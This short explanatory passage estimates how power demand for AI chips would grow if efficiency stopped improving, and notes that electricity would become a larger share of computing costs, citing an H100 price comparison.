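If efficiency stopped improving, power demand would grow as fast as computing. If chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's chips would need 2.5 times as much power as the previous year's, instead of about 1.8 times. After five years, a year's chips would need 98 times as much power as at the start, instead of 18 times.

But output probably wouldn't keep growing that fast, because part of its growth comes from gains in efficiency. Without those gains, the chips NVIDIA sold in the first nine months of 2025 would have provided only twice as much computing as those sold a year earlier, instead of nearly three times. An operator short of power would lose more growth, since its computing could grow only as fast as its power supply. Better software and smaller models could still increase the useful work from each operation.

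Electricity would also become a larger share of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues compare an H100's price of $30,000 in 2023 with about $3,000 for the electricity it uses over five years. If chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, the two costs would be equal, and further cuts in the price of chips would save less and less.
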